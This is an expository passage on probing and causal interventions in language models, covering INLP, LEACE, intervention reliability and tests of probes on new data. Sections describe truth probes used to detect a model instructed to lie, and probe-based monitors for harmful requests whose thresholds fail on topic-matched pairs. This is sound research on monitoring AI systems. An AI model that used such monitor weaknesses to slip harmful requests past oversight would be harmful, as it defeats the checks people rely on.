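To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. They have done this by removing neurons from the Pythia models and by editing the Othello model's representation of the board. If many coordinates carry the feature, they first have to work out what to remove.

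### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, let the probe decide. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector, a projection removes the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w = \left(I - \frac{w w^\top}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\right) h$$

Since $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every activation, this probe now gives all examples the same score. A different probe might still succeed, so the procedure repeats:

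1. Train a linear probe for the feature.
2. Project out its weight vectors, one for each value of the feature.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and return to step 2 unless it does about as badly as always giving the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the model on the altered activations, and compare its behaviour with what happens after removing the same number of random directions.

The first three steps are iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which researchers originally developed to remove bias from models.

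The earlier example with "cat" and "happy" shows why one round may not be enough. Let each feature be 0 or 1, independently of the other, with "cat" stored along $(1,0)$ and "happy" along $(1,1)$:

| Text | Activation | After projecting out $(1,-1)$ | After projecting out $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| Cat only | $(1,0)$ | $(0.5,0.5)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| Happy only | $(1,1)$ | $(1,1)$ | $(0,1)$ |
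| Both | $(2,1)$ | $(1.5,1.5)$ | $(0,1)$ |

Projecting out the weights of the probe for "cat", $(1,-1)$, moves $(2,1)$ to $(2,1) - \tfrac12(1,-1) = (1.5,1.5)$. A new probe can still get three of the four cases right by putting its threshold just above zero. The next round of INLP therefore removes $(1,1)$ as well, which leaves nothing at all. "Happy" is gone too, although nobody meant to remove it. (The last column shows a better choice of direction, explained below.)

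### What BERT needed for predicting words

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to six linguistic features in BERT, whose activations have length 768. They removed each feature just before the model's output and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In one version BERT could see the word and only had to reproduce it, which it did 94% of the time.

| Feature | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
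|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries with accuracy far above the 59% expected from always guessing the most common label, yet removing the boundary information from the activations didn't hurt the model's performance on the task. Across the six features, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the task was only 0.085, so Elazar and colleagues conclude that high probe accuracy doesn't imply that the model uses a feature.

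The result for phrase boundaries supports that conclusion well, but the correlation adds little. Six features are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the measure of importance is doubtful. The more directions were removed for a feature, the more word accuracy dropped, without exception. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the differences in the number of directions removed make it hard to say which feature matters most.

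They also checked whether the damage came from the intended feature by giving the model the correct labels alongside the altered activations and retraining the output layer. Word accuracy returned to 93% or more for every feature except grammatical relation, which reached 74%. This check is a little lenient, because adding labels and retraining also raised the unaltered model's accuracy by three to four points.

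In a harder version, BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context and was right 57% of the time. Removing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered this to 33%, while random removal lowered it to 55%. Accuracy fell most on grammatical words, and in one case BERT guessed "rotate" instead of "and". It fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

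The layer where a feature is easiest to read may not be the one where it matters most. When BERT could see the word, removing the 12 part-of-speech tags did the most damage at layer 11, where performance fell by 41 points, though probes were more than 80% accurate at every layer. *LEACE* (2023) repeated the experiment with a more precise method and also found the effect concentrated in layer 11. Linear probes for part of speech, however, do best in earlier layers.

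### Removing less with mean projection and LEACE

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes the directions a linear probe uses to predict a feature, rather than the directions in which the model stores it. Each round can therefore leave some of the feature behind and remove some unrelated information, and these unintended losses accumulate over many rounds.

Mean projection avoids the repetition. For each value of the feature, it takes the average activation of the examples with that value, subtracts the average of all the others, and projects out the resulting directions all at once. In the example, activations average $(1.5,0.5)$ with a cat and $(0.5,0.5)$ without, so the difference is $(1,0)$. After the projection, shown in the last column of the table, "cat" is no longer readable and "happy" is intact.

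One projection is enough because it makes the groups' average activations equal. Cross-entropy is convex in a linear probe's score, so the probe's average loss on a group of examples is at least its loss on their average activation. If every group has the same average activation, no linear probe can get a lower cross-entropy than the best one that gives every example the same score.

LEACE, introduced by Nora Belrose and others, also guarantees that no linear probe can succeed. It accounts for the correlations between coordinates so that it changes the activations as little as possible on average.

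Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared the methods on three of the features Elazar and colleagues had used. These are BERT's accuracies at reproducing visible words, with the result of removing equally many random directions in brackets:

| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
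|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

INLP removed between 240 and 779 directions, while the other methods removed only one per label, for a total of 12 to 45. For the 12 tags, performance fell 21 points with INLP but only 4 with LEACE, even though LEACE left less of the feature for a probe to read. Most of the damage from INLP probably came from losing other information. LEACE also kept the activations much closer to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.89 for each feature, compared with INLP's 0.31 for grammatical relation and 0.37 for the 45 tags.

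For grammatical relation and the 45 tags, random removal did even more damage than INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues count this against INLP, but the comparison was not quite fair. Removing 779 random directions from an activation with 768 dimensions leaves nothing, whereas INLP's directions partly overlapped. When BERT predicted hidden words, for example, removing 738 INLP directions lowered the rank of the activations by only 425. Still, so little of the activation survives either way that the test can't show much about grammar.

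The random control has the opposite weakness for mean projection and LEACE. Removing 12 to 45 random directions hardly affects BERT, so removing almost any prominent feature would look important by comparison. Removing a different but related feature is more informative. Lasri and colleagues did this by training INLP separately on nouns and verbs. Removing the noun directions at the verb's position or the verb directions at the subject's position had little effect on verb agreement. A probe trained on both nouns and verbs could read grammatical number almost perfectly, but removing its directions mainly affected the subject. BERT therefore seems to use separate directions for noun number and verb number, which the shared probe's accuracy did not show.

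Any of these methods can still remove the wrong feature if the labels correlate with something else. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

### Completeness and intervention selectivity

A good intervention changes the target feature thoroughly and leaves other features alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned these requirements into scores. Completeness measures how fully an edit changes the target feature, and intervention selectivity measures how far it leaves other information unchanged. (A probe's selectivity, which compares real with random labels, is a different quantity.)

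Both scores come from validation probes, which the researchers train on separate data and don't use to design the edit. Let $p$ be such a probe's probabilities for the target feature after the edit, and let $q$ and $q'$ be another probe's probabilities for a different feature before and after. The distance $\mathrm{TV}$ between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. If the edit is meant to remove a feature with $c$ possible values, the ideal result is the uniform distribution $u$, which gives each value a probability of $1/c$:

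$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{c}{c-1}\,\mathrm{TV}(p, u), \qquad \text{intervention selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}(q, q')}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the largest possible distance from $q$. Suppose an edit is meant to remove information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, but the validation probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.8. The distance from an even split is 0.3, so completeness is $1 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.4$. If the edit also lowers the probability that another noun is plural from 0.9 to 0.7, intervention selectivity is $1 - 0.2/0.9$, or about 0.78. When an edit is meant to change the feature to another value instead of removing it, completeness is the probability that the probe gives to the new value.

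Canby and colleagues tested six methods on verb agreement in BERT. The target feature was whether the subject was singular or plural, and the other feature was whether a distracting noun, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys", was singular or plural. The table gives each method's results in the last layer, at the strength that worked best. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the other two scores.

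| Method | Completeness | Intervention selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, another linear removal method | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep, which moves the activation across INLP's boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three methods that follow a neural probe's gradient | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |

INLP and AlterRep used the same probes, so their results differ because INLP removes the feature and AlterRep reverses it. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal produces unnatural activations, since the subject of an English sentence is always either singular or plural. The validation probes were not trained on such activations, so the low completeness scores may partly reflect the probes' errors.

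AlterRep also had the largest effect on behaviour, lowering BERT's accuracy on verb forms from 98.6% to almost zero at most of the intervention strengths. Its effect was larger partly because reversing a yes-or-no feature can make every answer wrong, while removing it should leave the model guessing.

The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12. This could mean that BERT stores the subject's number less linearly in its earlier layers, but the study covers only one model and one pair of features.

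*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that doesn't need a probe. It changes the activation in the direction that most raises the score of one verb form and lowers that of the other. In the last layer, this direction is the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. On a similar test of verb agreement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method's reliability was 0.87, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep and less than 0.5 for two gradient methods. In the smallest Pythia model, its reliability was 0.89, compared with 0.49 for AlterRep.

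These results make the method attractive for controlling a model, but less useful for finding out whether the model relies on grammatical number. An edit that directly raises the score of "are" will change the verb even if the model has no general feature for plurals.

### Why unchanged behaviour doesn't prove disuse

If removing a feature changes the model's behaviour, and the controls are good, the model probably uses that feature. If the behaviour doesn't change, that is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tested this second inference on a task where the relevant features were known. Models related to BERT had to decide whether one sentence follows from another when a noun phrase has been replaced. For example, "A dog barked" implies "An animal barked", but "No dog barked" doesn't imply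 "No animal barked". The answer depends on the relation between the two phrases and on whether the context reverses the direction of the inference.

In one model, INLP lowered a probe's accuracy on the relation from 81% to 40% and on the context from 88% to 41%. The model's task accuracy, originally 79.8%, changed by less than 0.1 points in each case. Removing both features together made no real difference either. The researchers then removed the correct answer itself, and task accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. By the reasoning of amnesic probing, this would mean that the correct answer is irrelevant to the model's output. The method doesn't always fail, since removing the correct answer from a similar model lowered accuracy by 16.5 points.

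Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removed too few directions. It removes few for features with two or three values, and the activations may hold the same information in many forms. They tried the opposite edit, mnestic probing, which keeps only the directions that the probes found. Task accuracy rose quickly as they added directions for the correct answer, and nearly as quickly for the relation. For the context, it rose little faster than with ordinary directions from the activation. Random directions gave erratic results, and three were sometimes enough to match the original accuracy, so a single random control can mislead. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares its ablations with 500 random directions.

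There are several other ways for a model to use a feature that researchers have apparently removed:

- **It remains in nonlinear form.** If a feature is the exclusive-or of two coordinates that are each active half the time, the averages with and without it are already equal. INLP, mean projection and LEACE then find nothing to remove, but a later feed-forward layer can still compute it.
- **Later layers restore it.** When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.
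- **Other components take over.** Removing any one of the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, did almost no damage.

*Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction is especially weak evidence. In the example with "cat" and "happy", a probe retrained after one projection was still right in three of four cases. Technical mistakes can have the same effect. In that study's experiments on a Pythia model, the final-layer probe read activations after a rescaling step, but the ablation changed them before it.

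### The direction that reads and the direction that changes

An edit can also fail because it follows a probe's weights too literally. For a regression probe with penalty strength $\lambda$, the best weights are

$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} r$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $r$ lists each coordinate's covariance with the feature. As the penalty grows, the weights of the probe for "cat" turn from $(1,-1)$ towards $(1,0)$, the direction that stores it. Adding $(1,0)$ to an activation changes "cat" alone, whereas adding $(1,-1)$ also lowers "happy".

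*Pretty Linear Liars* (November 2026) reports that unpenalized regression probes could predict a feature well and yet be poor guides for interventions. With a suitable penalty, the probes pointed in directions where the activations vary a lot, and edits along them mostly had the intended effect. These directions were also close to ones the study found by directly optimizing the effect of an edit, without regard to how well they predict the feature. The study recommends choosing the penalty by how well interventions work rather than by prediction error.

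Probes can reach similar accuracy with very different weights. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regressions to tell true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100% at every penalty they tried. But the 30 sparse autoencoder latents that mattered most to the probe with the strongest penalty had only 7% overlap with the top 30 for the probe with no penalty.

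For their main experiment, published in September, they therefore used a different kind of truth probe, which doesn't require choosing a penalty. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and asked it whether each statement was true or false. They then ranked 16,384 latents by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how much a small change in it would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents, when fewer than one would be expected by chance.

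The researchers removed equally large sets of latents and counted how many of the model's answers flipped:

| Latents removed | Main test | Average of five seeds | Held-out statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13–27% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The main test ranges from 16 latents to 54. Comparing 27% with 6% overstates the gap, which was under five points across five seeds and under four on held-out statements. The shared latents are also expected to have some advantage, because one of the rankings selects for influence on the answer. However, the top 16 latents from that ranking alone flipped only 5.4% of answers, so combining the rankings does add something. The amount removed doesn't explain the result either. The probe's own top 16 latents made up 13.9% of the activation's length, compared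 with 5.7% for the shared set, but removing them had less effect.

Despite the paper's title, the probe in this case found something the model uses, since removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. The probe's weights alone are a poor guide to which latents are responsible, because a latent can point in the probe's direction and almost never be active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 latents by their contribution to the probe's score, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers.

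Removing the shared latents didn't make the model honest. It flipped 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The study covers one model, one layer and one autoencoder, so the effect sizes may differ in other settings.

### A steering test that failed its own check

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026), Han, Kim and Jeon examined a common use of probes on models that write out their reasoning. If a probe can predict the final answer partway through, researchers often conclude that the model has already decided. That conclusion may be wrong, because a model that is still weighing several candidates also names them, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it.

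In Qwen3.5-4B on artificial puzzles, a probe applied just before the name of a wrong candidate identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. A probe for the final answer at the same positions was right 22.1% of the time, barely above its baseline of 18.6%. In Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, the final answer was instead much easier to read than the next option mentioned. The two experiments also differed in task, positions and type of probe, so it is unclear which difference caused the reversal.

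Han and colleagues then tried to test whether the model uses the feature the probe reads. They pushed activations at layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B by 40% of their length, in the direction that most raised the probe's score for a different candidate. They had decided beforehand to trust the method only if the push changed the model's answer when applied at the point where the model writes it. It changed none of 400 answers. The edit was reaching the model, because at other positions it changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. They recorded the result as uninterpretable. Without the check, the lack of effect could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model ignores the feature.

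In an exploratory follow-up, they replaced the whole activation just before one candidate's name with the activation from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no edit. They point out that changing the next name this way is almost guaranteed to work, because the complete activation at that point must contain whatever later layers need to write the name. Replacing all of it therefore can't show which part the model used.

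## Testing probes for places, truth and errors on new kinds of data

Interventions test whether a model uses a feature. Testing a probe on unfamiliar data can show whether the probe found the intended feature in the first place, or only something that accompanied it in the training examples.

Most probing studies test on a randomly held-out share of their examples. The test examples then come from the same sources, topics and sentence templates as the training examples, so a shortcut that works on one set usually works on the other. For example, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, trained probes to sort 1,128 questions into six levels on a scale that teachers use, from recalling a fact to creating something new. The questions came from two collections, one of computer science students' queries and one of multiple-choice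 items, and cross-validation mixed the two.

Accuracy reached 90% by layer 2 in one model and by layer 11 in another. But even at the earliest layers, accuracy was much higher than the 17% expected from guessing, and Raimondi and Gabbrielli attribute this to word cues. If some levels are more common in one collection, a probe could also score higher by recognizing which collection an item came from. Training on one collection and testing on the other would remove that advantage.

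In held-out-group testing, researchers divide the examples by region, topic, language or type of error. They train the probe on all the groups but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat for each group. A shortcut that works only in the training groups then doesn't help the probe on the test group. Tests on English text alone could not have revealed that the "living room" latent fails on French. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the activations may contain the feature in a form that the probe couldn't learn from the other groups.

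### Predicting places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people and creative works through Llama-2 models, along with news headlines. They then tried to predict where or when each belonged from the activation at its last token. Their probes used linear regression with a squared penalty on the weights, and they scored them by the share of variance explained:

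$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. A probe can score below 0 if its predictions are worse than the average. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters:

| Names | Number | Target | Linear probe | Neural probe |
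|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.75 | 0.74 |

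Neural probes did hardly any better than linear ones, so whatever location and date information the probes found was linearly readable. An $R^2$ near 0.9 can still leave large errors. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and got an $R^2$ of about 0.9 for places, with a median error of about 760 km.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised a more basic objection themselves. Suppose the model has a separate direction $u_c$ of length 1 for each country $c$, all of them perpendicular, and the activation for a place contains the direction of its country. A latitude probe could then use the weights

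$$w = \sum_c \text{lat}_c\, u_c$$

where $\text{lat}_c$ is the country's average latitude. This probe would put every place in the middle of its country. The model would represent only which country a place is in, and all the geography would come from the labels that the researchers gave the probe. Barenholtz calculated how well such a map would score. Knowing only the country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is higher than any of the Llama-2 probes reached.

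Holding out a whole country tests this possibility. If the model had only separate country directions, the probe would have no weight on the missing country's direction and would predict the same default position for every place in it. Gurnee and Tegmark measured the result by proximity error, which is the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to a place's true position than its own prediction is. For dates, it works the same way along a timeline. The table again shows the largest model:

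| Group left out | Error when included in training | Error when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| US state | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| New York City borough | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Century (historical figures) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Decade (songs, films and books) | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Year (headlines) | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Random guessing would give 0.5, but a fairer comparison is always predicting the middle of the map, which would give about 0.29 on an evenly filled circular map. The probes did better than this for countries and states but not for boroughs. Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions for held-out countries and states and found that the probe put places in the correct relative position, judged by the angle between the true and predicted centers, but not in the correct absolute position. They consider this weak evidence that the activations encode some geography of their own, which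 the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that broader yes-or-no features could produce the same result. For example, a feature for West Africa would let a probe place Ghana near its neighbours without any map.

Leaving a century out of the training data barely affected the date probe, but this test is easier. The probe can usually interpolate from the centuries on either side.

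Barenholtz left out larger groups. When each of five continents was held out in turn, every probe had an $R^2$ below zero, in both Llama-2 and a Pythia model. A probe that ignored its input would also score below zero, because the average position of the other four continents is further from the missing continent than the overall average is. The negative scores therefore don't show that the activations misled the probes. When each fifth of the death years was held out in turn, the $R^2$ was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia. A probe that ignored its input would score about −0.5 if the years were evenly spread, so some information about the order of events carried over.

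Barenholtz mainly argues that word associations could explain much of the original result. He trained the same probes on word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. Probes on the average of the vectors for the words in a name explained about half the variance in coordinates. Probes on vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, with one fixed list per article, explained 79%, about the same as for Pythia but less than the roughly 90% for Llama-2. This comparison favors the article vectors in one way, because each article is already matched to the right place, while a language model has to infer which place a name refers to.

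Some of his results also suggest that Llama-2 represents more about a place's location than its country. Within countries, the latitudes predicted from Llama-2's activations had a correlation of 0.35 with the true ones, compared with 0.06 for standard word vectors. When he removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlation rose to 0.55. The activations therefore contained finer information about location than the original probe had used.

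The model may not use latitude and longitude, even if a probe can read them accurately from its activations. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that it instead represents a place as a mixture of nearby reference points at several scales. For dates, however, they have some evidence that the model uses the information. They found a neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model that tracked release dates. They fixed this neuron at different values while the model completed sentences about when a song, a film and a book were written, and the predicted decade changed in all three cases. This shows that one date-related neuron can affect an answer, but it doesn't establish that the model uses a timeline.

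### Why the word "not" broke truth probes

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a neural probe to tell true statements from false ones. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then found that it failed on statements containing "not". Its training statements were all affirmative, so it could have learned a feature that correlates with truth only in affirmative statements.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, identified a likely candidate. They built sets of simple statements on single topics and made negated versions by inserting "not". They then compared each statement's truth with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 gave to its text:

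| Statements | Correlation between truth and probability |
|---|---|
| A city is in a country | 0.85 |
| A city is not in a country | −0.63 |
| A Spanish word means an English word | 0.95 |
| A Spanish word does not mean an English word | −0.89 |

After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. A probe that detects closely associated words would therefore do well on affirmative statements and badly on negated ones. Training the probe on both kinds should help, because word association then gives the wrong answer about as often as the right one.

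To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one set of statements and tested them on sets with other topics and sentence structures. Adding negated city statements to the training data raised average accuracy, mostly through better results on negated Spanish translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, although neither kind looks much like the statements in the other sets. In the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained only on these number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations. It is hard to think of a shortcut based on particular words that would work on both the comparisons and the translations.

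Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings in text that contained no factual claims. These probes did well on Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so the truth probes must have found something other than probability. They caution that their statements are uncontroversial, so the experiments can't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

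Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They model the activation for a statement as

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p$ is $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

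The difference between the average true and false activation is then $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. A probe that learns $t_G + t_P$ from affirmative statements can separate negated ones only to the extent that the two differences point the same way, and

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are equally long, the probe can only guess on negated statements. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe tends to get them backwards. In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction from false to true for city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were perpendicular somewhat later, and finally the same. The formula would fit this pattern if $t_P$ started out longer than $t_G$ and ended up shorter.

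Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares from statements and their negations on six topics, including chemical symbols, animal classes and the home countries of inventors. They left out one topic at a time and tested the directions on it. In LLaMA3-8B, $t_G$ separated true from false statements well, whether affirmative or negated, while $t_P$ got nearly all the negated ones wrong, as expected. The researchers subtracted the missing topic's own average from its activations, which automatically puts the boundary in a good place if about half the statements are true. So the test shows that the direction carries over to new topics, but not that a threshold does.

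The complete classifier also learns where to put the boundary. It was 94% accurate on simple statements and about 95% accurate at detecting lies in more realistic scenarios, where the model itself made false statements after reading some context. Logistic regression did equally well on new topics but much worse on these lies and on new types of statement, such as those that join two claims with "and" or "or". A test that held out only topics would not have shown this difference.

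A probe can transfer well and still have a direction that works poorly for interventions. Marks and Tegmark added truth directions to the activations of false Spanish translations and measured how far this moved the model's judgement towards the one it gave true translations. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of averages moved it 85% of the way and the logistic regression direction only 33%, although the two probes classified these statements about equally well. But the difference of averages computed from the likely and unlikely texts also moved it 70% of the way. Truth and probability are closely correlated in Spanish translations, so the intervention may have worked partly by making the statements seem more plausible.

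### Leaving out one type of error at a time

A probe for reasoning errors may also learn the marks of particular errors. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) generated 500 arithmetic problems from 12 templates, each with two to four steps, and made copies in which an earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. In their main test, the correct and corrupted versions of a problem differed only in the first step's answer, and a logistic regression used the model's activations to tell them apart. Its AUC at the best layer was 0.985 to 0.997 in four Llama and Qwen models, one of which they tested both with and without extended reasoning. The best of six measures based on the model's output probabilities reached an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.69.

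They then trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth:

| Error left out of training | AUC, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Answer too large by 1 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Wrong operation, such as adding instead of multiplying | 0.93–1.00 |
| Wrong unit | 1.00 |
| Answer ten times too large | 1.00 |
| Wrong percentage, such as 70% instead of 30% | 0.99–1.00 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that the probe detects corruption in general. It transfers impressively, but some of the transfer may come from the text itself. When they averaged the activations over all tokens, the AUC was about 0.91 at layer 0, before any attention. That average depends only on which tokens are present, so it can't show whether an answer follows from the question. The templates draw prices, rates and counts from fixed lists, so correct answers may tend to be round numbers, and all five types of error could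 make the answers look unusual. At the last token, the AUC was exactly 0.5 at layer 0 and rose by about 0.4 after one layer, so the network does move the information to that token.

The design leaves two other doubts. Goel and colleagues pooled the correct examples across the five tests. If the probe therefore saw the same correct examples in training and testing, it could have learned to give them low scores, which would raise the AUC even if what it learned about one error type didn't help it detect another. In a separate test they held out entire problems, and the AUC changed by at most 0.003. But other problems from the same 12 templates would have remained in the training data, so holding out whole templates would be a stronger test.

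The same probe did no better than chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong, with an AUC between 0.47 and 0.53 on the corrupted problems. This estimate is based on few failures, because the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems without an error, and only those could count as failures caused by the error. Still, a positive result from this probe would mean that an earlier step looks wrong, not that the error will change the final answer from right to wrong.

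### When a threshold doesn't carry over

AUC measures only how well a probe ranks examples, but a probe that raises alarms also needs a threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests are normally distributed around 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is 0.998, and a threshold that catches 95% of harmful requests raises a false alarm on 0.9% of harmless ones. If every score is 2.5 higher on new data, the AUC is still 0.998, but the old threshold raises a false alarm on 56% of harmless requests.

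In *The Entanglement Wall* (July 2026), Schwarz found a problem of this kind in probes for harmful requests. He built the probes from the difference between the average activations on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, and set a threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests. On new harmful requests from the same source and 250 challenging harmless ones, the probes ranked harmful above harmless almost perfectly and raised false alarms on at most 1.2% of the harmless ones.

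He then applied the same probes and thresholds to 70 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair were on the same topic, but only one asked for something harmful. For instance, one might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack.

| Model | AUC, original kind of data | AUC, matched pairs | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
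| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.75 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.81 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.82 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.86 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The probes had evidently learned to detect dangerous topics. They also picked up some differences between the requests themselves, since the harmful request scored higher than the harmless one in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a harmless request about one topic often scored higher than a harmful request about another, so no single threshold could separate them well. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the matched pairs, the two error rates averaged 23% to 33% on the remaining pairs.

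Logistic regression and two nonlinear probes trained on the same original data made the opposite mistake. They blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Classifiers based on word counts or short character sequences had an AUC of at least 0.976 on the original kind of data and at most 0.57 on the pairs, so a classifier could do well on the original test by recognizing little more than vocabulary.

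Schwarz also compared ten ways of reading the activations, using three of the models. Some compared activations with fixed reference examples, some learned from a separate collection of 4,082 requests, and some trained on the matched pairs themselves. Two of the methods that learned from the separate collection adjusted for correlations between coordinates. They ranked the 70 pairs well, with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.97. He set their thresholds on part of that collection and kept them fixed for all four of his sets of matched pairs, which include 450 pairs in total:

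| Test data | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Requests used to set the threshold | 95% | 0.2% |
| The 70 pairs | 87–97% | 13–26% |
| The other three sets of pairs | 56–91% | 5–14% |

These methods did much better than the original probes, but their false-alarm rate, which was 0.2% on the data used to set the threshold, still rose to at least 13% on the 70 pairs. On the other sets, the main problem was missed harmful requests. A threshold can therefore produce too many false alarms or miss too many harmful requests on new data, and the AUC doesn't show which to expect.

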